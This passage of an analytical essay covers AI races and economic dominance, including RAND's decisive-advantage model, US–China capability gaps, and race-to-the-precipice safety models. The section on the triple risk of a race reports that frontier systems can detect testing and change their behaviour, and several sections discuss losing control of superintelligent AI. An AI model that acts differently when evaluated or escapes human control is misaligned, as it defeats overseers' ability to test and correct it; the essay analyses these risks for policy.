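Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. Its government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. A small group that had staged a coup might do this. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

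A second AI power makes hoarding more expensive, because customers that American companies turned away could go to Chinese ones. But rivalry with China is also the most likely reason Washington would try it.

A leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It might start with $1 trillion of self-replicating equipment that doubled every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, compared with roughly $400 trillion of productive capital everywhere else. He thinks this is plausible but unlikely.

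### Whether copying can keep up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson expects too much from copying. If AI makes the leader's technology advance 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Engineers elsewhere would still need months to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because hardly anyone in the leading country would know the secrets.

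Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too. Imitators start with clues, so he sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation. Kokotajlo accepts this for countries whose AI is about as good as the leader's, but he thinks AI that was six months behind would be far too weak. Davidson conceded that this was plausible during the fastest period of software progress. He expects that period to end while the world is still building the new factories, which might leave followers years to catch up.

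If Kokotajlo is right, how fast a country can copy depends on whether it already has good AI. A close rival could copy at something like machine speed, and so could its customers. A country with no access to such AI would copy at human speed, and a lead of a few months might be enough to beat it.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

A leader might also pull away without any sudden acceleration in AI research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, studies how this could happen. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its early lead in AI reinforces itself until nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time to matter. A leader can be far ahead without having this advantage if the gap is closing.

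The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower:

- technology, or how good each side's AI systems are
- deployment, or how widely each economy uses them
- hardware, or how much computing capacity each has to run them

Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so zero means parity and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. If nothing else affects them, the gaps shrink as the follower copies and invests. A decay rate of 0.14 a year would halve a gap in about five years.

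Several feedback loops counteract this decay. Better technology leads to wider use, which gives developers experience that improves the technology. Both raise income, and some of that income pays for more hardware, allowing still wider use.

When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has faded, two equations describe technology and deployment:

change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − a × technology gap

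change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − b × deployment gap

Here β is how much use improves technology, ρ is how much better technology widens use, and a and b are the two decay rates. Both gaps can keep growing only if:

β × ρ > a × b

The technology gap grows only if the deployment gap is more than a/β times the technology gap. The deployment gap grows only if it is less than ρ/b times the technology gap. Both gaps can grow at once only if a/β is less than ρ/b, which is the earlier condition rearranged.

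So the lead can grow even if AI never designs its own successors. If AI does design them, a may turn negative. A lead in technology would then increase itself, and the gap would grow even if β and ρ are small. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI until it has paid for more data centres. Let μ be how strongly an income gap widens the hardware gap, and c the rate at which the hardware gap decays. If investment responds quickly to productivity, the lead grows if:

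β × μ > a × (c − μ)

Sytsma gives example values for four scenarios, and putting them into the two conditions produces these results:

| Scenario | β × ρ | a × b | If hardware is plentiful | β × μ | a × (c − μ) | If hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Gap closes | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Gap grows | 0.01 | 0.015 | Gap closes over decades |
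| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Gap grows | 0.09 | 0.02 | Gap grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 | −0.01 | Gap grows | 0.015 | 0.005 | Gap grows |

In the development flywheel, 0.81 is about twenty times 0.04, so the lead grows quickly even though each gap would shrink quickly on its own. The "stable gap" lasts only because hardware is scarce. With plentiful hardware, 0.08 exceeds 0.0225 and the leader pulls away.

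American chip controls on China would widen the hardware gap and give the leader more room to deploy AI, which would loosen the one constraint that keeps the lead from growing in that scenario.

### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing values at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to higher productivity either quickly or slowly. The most extreme outcome was a hundredfold income gap, which would require a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year if the two sides started with equal incomes.

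| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
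| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. The middle group also counts as divergent, although on average the leader's income was only about 30% higher after 20 years.

These shares are not probabilities. The simulations drew the technology feedback uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of them had an intelligence explosion built in. The upper limit rests on guesses, including that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software survives copying.

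Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and two through the flywheel. The gap appeared in about 78% of the simulations with an explosion and 5% of those without. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10% chance would therefore put the overall risk of such a gap at about 13%. At a 50% chance, the risk would be about 42%.

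The slower routes leave more time to respond. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's shorter article about the model, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's advanced compute, supply chains and ability to expand. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through procurement rules and technical standards. The table gives the share of cases in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

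| Follower's policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, with an intelligence explosion | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Full-stack denial, without one | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, with an intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, without one | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one.

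Acting early helps most against an intelligence explosion. In that case, strong denial succeeds about 25% of the time if the follower starts early, roughly twice as often as if it starts at a fivefold gap. Without an explosion, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial. Sytsma's conclusion that timing matters more than force is therefore too simple.

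A follower may not have these tools anyway. Full-stack denial closely resembles what the United States, the current leader, is doing to China. China could try sabotage instead, but that could start a war.

The model assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that people keep control of it. It holds the feedbacks constant and measures income without translating it into military power. If catching up became easier as the gap widened, as it often has in the past, the gap would eventually stop growing, but it could still be very large. Sytsma also found that a decisive advantage remained possible when AI only partly replaces people. The model has only two blocs and no alliances. This is a serious omission for the argument about rival programmes, because a real follower could pool its resources with other countries.

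### How far behind the followers are

The measured gap between American and Chinese models is far smaller than the extreme gaps in the simulations. Epoch AI combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, and finds that American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Open-weight models are closer. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI estimated in October 2025. The gap may be larger than four months suggests. It averaged 8 index points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace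 8 points take nearly seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures may differ because scores jump when new models are released, or because the frontier moved faster in 2026.

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model reportedly did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

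Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, convinced some people that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably about six, and added that "the months are denser now".

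Results also depend on the task. British and American government testers found that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A country that needed to defend itself against the leader's cyberattacks would care more about cyber capabilities than about websites. Still, open models have been catching up. According to The Decoder, UK AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

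A gap of 3% in test scores can look negligible, but it could represent a few weeks of progress or a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index. In October, the state-owned China Daily put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

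Most of the estimates of the follower's lag in months fall between four and eight. If the relevant capability doubles every six months, a lag of that length means the leader has between 1.6 and 2.5 times as much as the follower. If it ever doubles every month, the leader would have between 16 and 256 times as much.

### The cost of matching the leader late

In their Minnesota Law Review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that followers can probably stay close indefinitely. Training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but they think training an equally good one six months later is cheap.

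A follower can stay close partly because a model's performance rises slowly with training compute. Suppose doubling performance takes 1,000 times as much compute. A developer with a seventh of the leader's compute, which is roughly China's position, could then reach 82% of the leader's performance. That might be enough to run a translation service but not to defend a bank against a cyberattack.

The other reason is that better methods halve the cost of training about every eight months. But over six months this saves only about 40%, so matching a model that cost $1 billion would still cost around $600 million.

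The best-known example of a follower catching up cheaply took much longer than six months. In late 2024, DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million but had come out about 21 months earlier. The $5 million also excludes DeepSeek's research costs. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this, and reply that OpenAI had research costs too and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for the research again.

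Training is also only part of the cost. Goldstein and Salib suggest that running ChatGPT for all its users may cost about $5 billion, or fifty times what GPT-4 cost to train. They use this to argue that training costs don't keep competitors out, though their essay deliberately leaves out the markets for chips and cloud computing. But it also means that a country can train a good model cheaply and still have too few chips to deploy it widely. In RAND's model, such a country would have closed the technology gap but not the deployment or hardware gaps.

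### What happens if the leader blocks copying

The measured gap is small partly because followers train on the outputs of the leader's own models, a practice called distillation. In July, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). Anthropic was then arguing for tighter export controls, so it had a reason to stress the problem. But Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) also found that Chinese developers were using distillation more widely, which could weaken the effect of American chip limits.

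American companies and the US government are now trying to stop this. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks on distillation and Washington's new limits on overseas data centres have delayed Chinese releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two measures as a sudden threat to methods Chinese developers have long relied on. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

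Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model were four months behind the frontier at release, Moonshot would be 10 months behind just before the next release on the old schedule and 16 months behind on a 12-month schedule. Its average lag would rise from seven months to ten. Other Chinese companies release models in between, so China as a whole would lose less ground. But a developer with less compute would probably also be further behind at each release.

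In RAND's stable-gap scenario with scarce hardware, the technology gap decays at a rate of 0.15 a year, so on its own it would halve in about four and a half years. If a block on distillation pushed the rate below 0.10, the gap would start to grow. The change needn't be dramatic, since the halving time would only have to rise to about seven years.

China may therefore be less of an AI power than its models suggest, because an AI power has to be able to keep building near-frontier models after others cut it off. The restrictions could also backfire by pushing China to develop better chips, much as South Korea learned to make the chemicals Japan had restricted. The next few Chinese releases should help show which effect is stronger. If they still arrive about seven months behind the American frontier, distillation probably mattered less than Anthropic claims.

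## How competition between programmes affects safety

A programme close enough behind the leader to restrain it is usually also close enough to overtake it. This gives both programmes a reason to skip tests and release systems early. Researchers have built formal models of when this happens and how much danger it adds.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The teams could be companies or states. The model has five quantities:

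- n is the number of teams
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ
- μ is the top of that range, and shows how much capability matters compared with cutting corners
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety)
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster)

In a simple model of this competition, each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, s, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.4. The risk of disaster is therefore 70%, although it would have been 40% if the more capable team had won.

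Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the most capable team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to it, because a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team gives up if:

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

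The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1), its safety equals its lead.

If capabilities lie between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). This gap is 1/3 with two teams and 1/4 with three, so the expected risk of disaster rises from 67% to 75%. The paper's general formula gives the same results. Each extra team adds less risk than the one before. A fourth brings it to 80% and a fifth to 83%.

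Enmity affects the risk more than adding a third team does. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level equal to twice its lead, and the risk drops to 42% with two teams and 53% with three. Three moderately hostile teams are therefore safer than two that each regard the other's success as a disaster.

The effect of an extra team also depends on what the teams know. These results come from putting full enmity into the paper's formulas:

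| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Three teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Three teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 75% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 75% | 16% | 22% |

In the middle row, adding a third team slightly lowers the risk when capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader takes risks if another team is close behind.

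The model assumes that any team can have total safety if it wants it. A lone team would have no reason to cut safety, so the model gives a monopoly no risk of disaster. It also leaves out the harm a monopolist could do by using a perfectly safe AI to oppress people. The model can therefore describe how rivalry adds to the risk of disaster without showing whether rivalry's benefits outweigh that risk.

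The effect of a new programme also depends on who counts as a team. Several American companies already compete at the frontier, so a Chinese programme may be more like a sixth team than a second. With full enmity, public capabilities and μ = 1, a sixth team adds only 2.4 percentage points to the risk of disaster. But if states fear each other more than companies do, the new team would also increase enmity.

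### What later models change

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. For two states, the chance that the one with the higher score wins is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

Here m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. When m is low, luck matters more and a state gains less by dropping precautions, so the race is usually safer.

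Whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities also depends on how much luck affects the race. Two states with this knowledge may compete less hard if they find they are far apart, and harder if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless luck matters so little that a small lead nearly decides the race.

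Historical cases show that accurate information about a rival's progress can either calm a race or intensify it. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built up its own stock quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik, a public success by a close rival, made the United States hurry its own satellite programme. Progress in AI is only partly visible to rivals, since anyone can test a released model but outsiders know little about the models companies keep to themselves.

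The losing state can also cause a disaster. If both states' carelessness matters equally, enmity is total and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's choice mattered. The assumption that either side can cause a disaster fits AI better, because rival companies release new systems every few months and any of them could go wrong.

A race can be more dangerous when one side trails than when the two are level. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a capable, very hostile laggard may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, in which case catching up would lower the shared risk. A weaker or less hostile laggard holds back until it catches up. China's models are only months behind, so if hostility is high enough, keeping China slightly behind could be more dangerous than letting it draw level.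 Nobody has a good way to measure that hostility.

In the same model, safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose two states are unwilling to use a system because it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If researchers cut that chance to 4% and both states then deploy the system, the combined risk rises from zero to nearly 8%. Safety research can still be worth doing, but states may offset some of its benefit by taking more risks.

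### When danger makes rivals more careful

Shared danger can also encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop AI development while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the better AI system gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

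Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race and 10% if they keep to the pace of safety research. Both are better off at the slower pace if racing adds a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. Each might still be tempted to pull ahead alone, so a shared interest in going slower doesn't guarantee that they will. The model predicts racing when the risk is low, restraint when it is high, and either outcome in between.

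Some writers call the middle case a trust dilemma. Each side would rather pause if it could rely on the other to pause too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites Katzke and Futerman, who argue that the contest for superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If they are right, a reliable way to check what the other side is doing might be enough for both to pause, without heavy penalties for cheating. Hidden capabilities also make restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

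Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. The model follows competing laboratories from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Three laboratories | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone | – | 57% |
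| All follow a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the comparison between the rows is informative. When one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down a little too, but the industry gets only about a quarter of the benefit it would get from a common rule. The risk would be 53% with two laboratories racing and 81% with four or five.

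Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. This somewhat supports an open research commons, although real laboratories would publish late or keep their best ideas secret.

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%.

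The results did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players took about as many unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, players had nearly twice the odds of choosing an unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. In the game, setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

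### Three risks of a race to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a race would put the United States at risk of being overtaken, of war and of losing control of AI.

One argument against racing is that the United States might be overtaken, since at most one side can win. On its own this is a weak argument, because a country that doesn't race can be overtaken too. It works only if American racing makes China try harder, which won't happen if China is already trying as hard as it can.

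Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that most of the race narrative came from American companies and officials. Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed some sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China.

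The Chinese government's published goals partly support them. None of the goals described earlier mentions superintelligence, although Beijing does want to lead the world in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) counts Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, among the firms explicitly aiming for superintelligence. A secret state programme wouldn't show up in public statements. American companies also often publish and sell their work while racing each other.

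It is plausible that China's leaders aren't rushing towards superintelligence in particular. American developers would still feel the pressure of a close rival, because Chinese companies release models only months behind the American frontier whatever their leaders intend. The leaders' intentions matter more for diplomacy, since a government that hasn't yet committed to a race should be easier to keep out of one.

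A race could cause a war in several ways. Governments might let AI make military decisions to save time, or misjudge the balance of power because AI is harder to count than missiles. A government might also attack because it feared its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage. Rendall and co-authors add that a race would worsen existing tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories.

A government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over superintelligence, because most policymakers are likely to treat it as science fiction. But the same disbelief would make governments careless about losing control of it. Trump and Xi's agreement in November that humans should be involved in military decisions makes one route to war less likely, if both sides keep to it.

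The argument that competition raises the risk of losing control of AI starts from the claim that unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI. A race then leaves less time for alignment research, draws people and money away from it and encourages secrecy. Developers will also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide for everyone. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 19% with two developers and 41% with five.

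Companies have commercial reasons to fix some failures, since customers don't want a model that lies to them or deletes their files, but much less reason to fix failures that customers can't see. Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A company could therefore release a dangerous model that had passed every test, and competition would do little to reveal the problem.

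The likelihood of this is very uncertain. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher.

### Whether a large lead is safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argued in 2024 that the United States should race to get well ahead, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", and could then use part of that lead to work on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports him on this point. With full enmity and public capabilities, the risk of disaster is 90% when the leader is 0.1 ahead and 20% when it is 0.8 ahead.

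A national lead is hard to turn into extra time for safety work when companies within the country are competing. If the United States is six months ahead of China, its developers could together pause for three months and still be ahead. But OpenAI can't pause alone if Anthropic or Google would overtake it. To pause together, the American companies would need a common rule, or the government would have to merge them into one project, which would concentrate power within the United States.

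The leader must also want to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner that the Trump administration wants dominance but has shown little concern about aligning superintelligence. They also doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States pulled ahead, or accept American safety rules afterwards at a tolerable cost.

Another version of the argument is that the more careful state should win. Suppose state A has a 70% chance of winning and would then cause a disaster with probability 20%, while state B would do so with probability 60%. The overall risk is:

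0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%

If A races harder, its chance of winning might rise to 85%. With B's behaviour unchanged, this lowers the overall risk only if A's own disaster risk stays below about 27%, so A can become only slightly more careless before the benefit disappears. If B responds by cutting its own precautions, that limit falls.

People also have reasons besides safety to care who wins. Someone who thinks an authoritarian victory would mean permanent repression might accept a higher risk of disaster to prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues call this high enmity, and races between people who feel that way are the most dangerous.

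Amadori and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to a single assumption about whether humans will keep control of superintelligence. Followers of what they call the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state with superintelligence to keep control of it and use it to overpower everyone else. Followers of the "extinction doctrine" also expect rapid progress, but think humanity will probably lose control. If the second group is right, a larger lead is useful only if it gives the leading state enough time to work out how to keep control.

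### Rules relaxed because of rivals

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The argument is common. President Trump has called AI safeguards a threat to American technological leadership. In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The same year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said America needed in order to beat China.

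These examples show that officials and companies use rivalry to argue against rules, but not how often the argument changes the outcome. Companies would prefer fewer rules even without a foreign rival, and Abiri agrees that the argument serves their interests. Congress didn't enact the ten-year ban, so the argument can fail.

Abiri argues that deregulation won't create the durable lead its supporters promise, because AI spreads too quickly. That is a reasonable reading of the past few years, but it would no longer hold if an early lead began to reinforce itself. Abiri also argues that good rules can speed up innovation. Much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation, and one review that Abiri cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is better evidence that rules needn't do much harm to competitiveness than that they speed up innovation.

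Abiri argues that deregulation makes countries less secure because it removes protections against cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. These dangers cross borders, so a country that relaxes its rules to keep up with a rival may endanger itself as well as the rival. The rival can justify relaxing its own rules on the same grounds.

### Safety measures despite the competition

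Competition hasn't stopped companies from taking precautions. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI gave up a planned October release while its rivals kept working, which is evidence that it doesn't always put speed first. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor in November, and releasing a model with known problems might have been bad for business anyway.

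The outside audits in September's White House accord are a more lasting measure and cover several rivals at once. According to Reuters, the companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Auditors could make it harder to hide a dangerous shortcut, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, raising every laboratory's safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because the laboratories respond by racing faster. Adding a common rule on speed lowers the risk to 4%. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they show why audits might help without ending a race.

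Some industry leaders now say they want common limits. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development to let safety research catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown.

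A company in a race could sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down alone. Company leaders' calls for limits are therefore good evidence that they would accept a common limit, but weak evidence that competition isn't pushing them to go faster. Critics warn that government limits could mainly protect the companies already in front. A limit on new frontier models could likewise preserve the American and Chinese lead over other countries.

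### Why loss of control would defeat the purpose of rivals

The case for a second AI power assumes that each power controls its own AI. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, it could dominate everyone, and it would matter little how many states had tried to build one. A second state couldn't use a system that no longer obeyed it to protect its allies or offer its customers an alternative. Even if just one state lost control, the balance of power would survive only if the other's AI was strong enough to contain the damage.

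Supporters of rival programmes have to weigh the abuse of power a rival could prevent against the added risk of losing control of AI. Suppose a monopolist would have a 40% chance of permanently abusing its power, and a rival would prevent half of those cases. The rival then removes 20 percentage points of risk. If losing control is as bad as permanent abuse, the rival is worth having only if it adds less than 20 points to the risk of losing control. If losing control is four times as bad, the limit is five points. None of the race models gives a realistic estimate of how much a second state would add to that risk.

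Rivals have one strong reason to cooperate, because neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to alignment even with competitors. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing alignment methods could similarly make both AI programmes safer while leaving each country able to resist the other. The benefit would be smaller if both then felt safe enough to deploy more dangerous systems.

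## How rivalry abroad concentrates power at home

Even if two countries can each resist the other, a handful of people in each might make all the important decisions about AI. A government that believes it is in a race has reasons to keep its AI work secret, subsidise its strongest companies, exempt them from competition law and take part in their decisions. If its rival does the same, power over AI is split between the two countries but becomes more concentrated within each.

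In the United States, companies have already cited the threat from China to ask for money and lighter rules, and officials have made the testing of frontier models more secret. But neither the United States nor China has merged its leading companies into a single project, and the fear that a small group could use AI to seize power is still a prediction.

### Companies use the race to gain influence

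*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how the American technology industry has used rivalry with China to get what it wants from government. One of the four gives many of the examples in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the country behind China. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the government's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times, in support of every policy it proposes.

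The military suppliers Palantir and Scale AI made the same argument when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Opponents of bills on antitrust, data protection and AI accountability also cited the arms race, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, and the antitrust reforms, which Congress considered in 2022, never became law.

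All this is good evidence of what companies asked for, but weaker evidence that they got it because of China. Palantir might have won its contracts anyway, and most bills in Congress fail. In 2024, opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he said he did so because it covered only the largest models, regardless of how risky their uses were.

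The companies also disagree about what winning requires. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to keep China behind, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Both have had allies in government. Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to researchers from think tanks that worried about AGI, and notes that President Trump's main AI appointees came from a circle of investors and companies with different interests. (The article's author discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded some of those think tanks.) So the race has helped particular companies gain influence without uniting the industry behind one policy.

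### The government takes more control

In 2026 the US government started to direct AI companies more closely. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. It lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government up to 30 days to review them before release.

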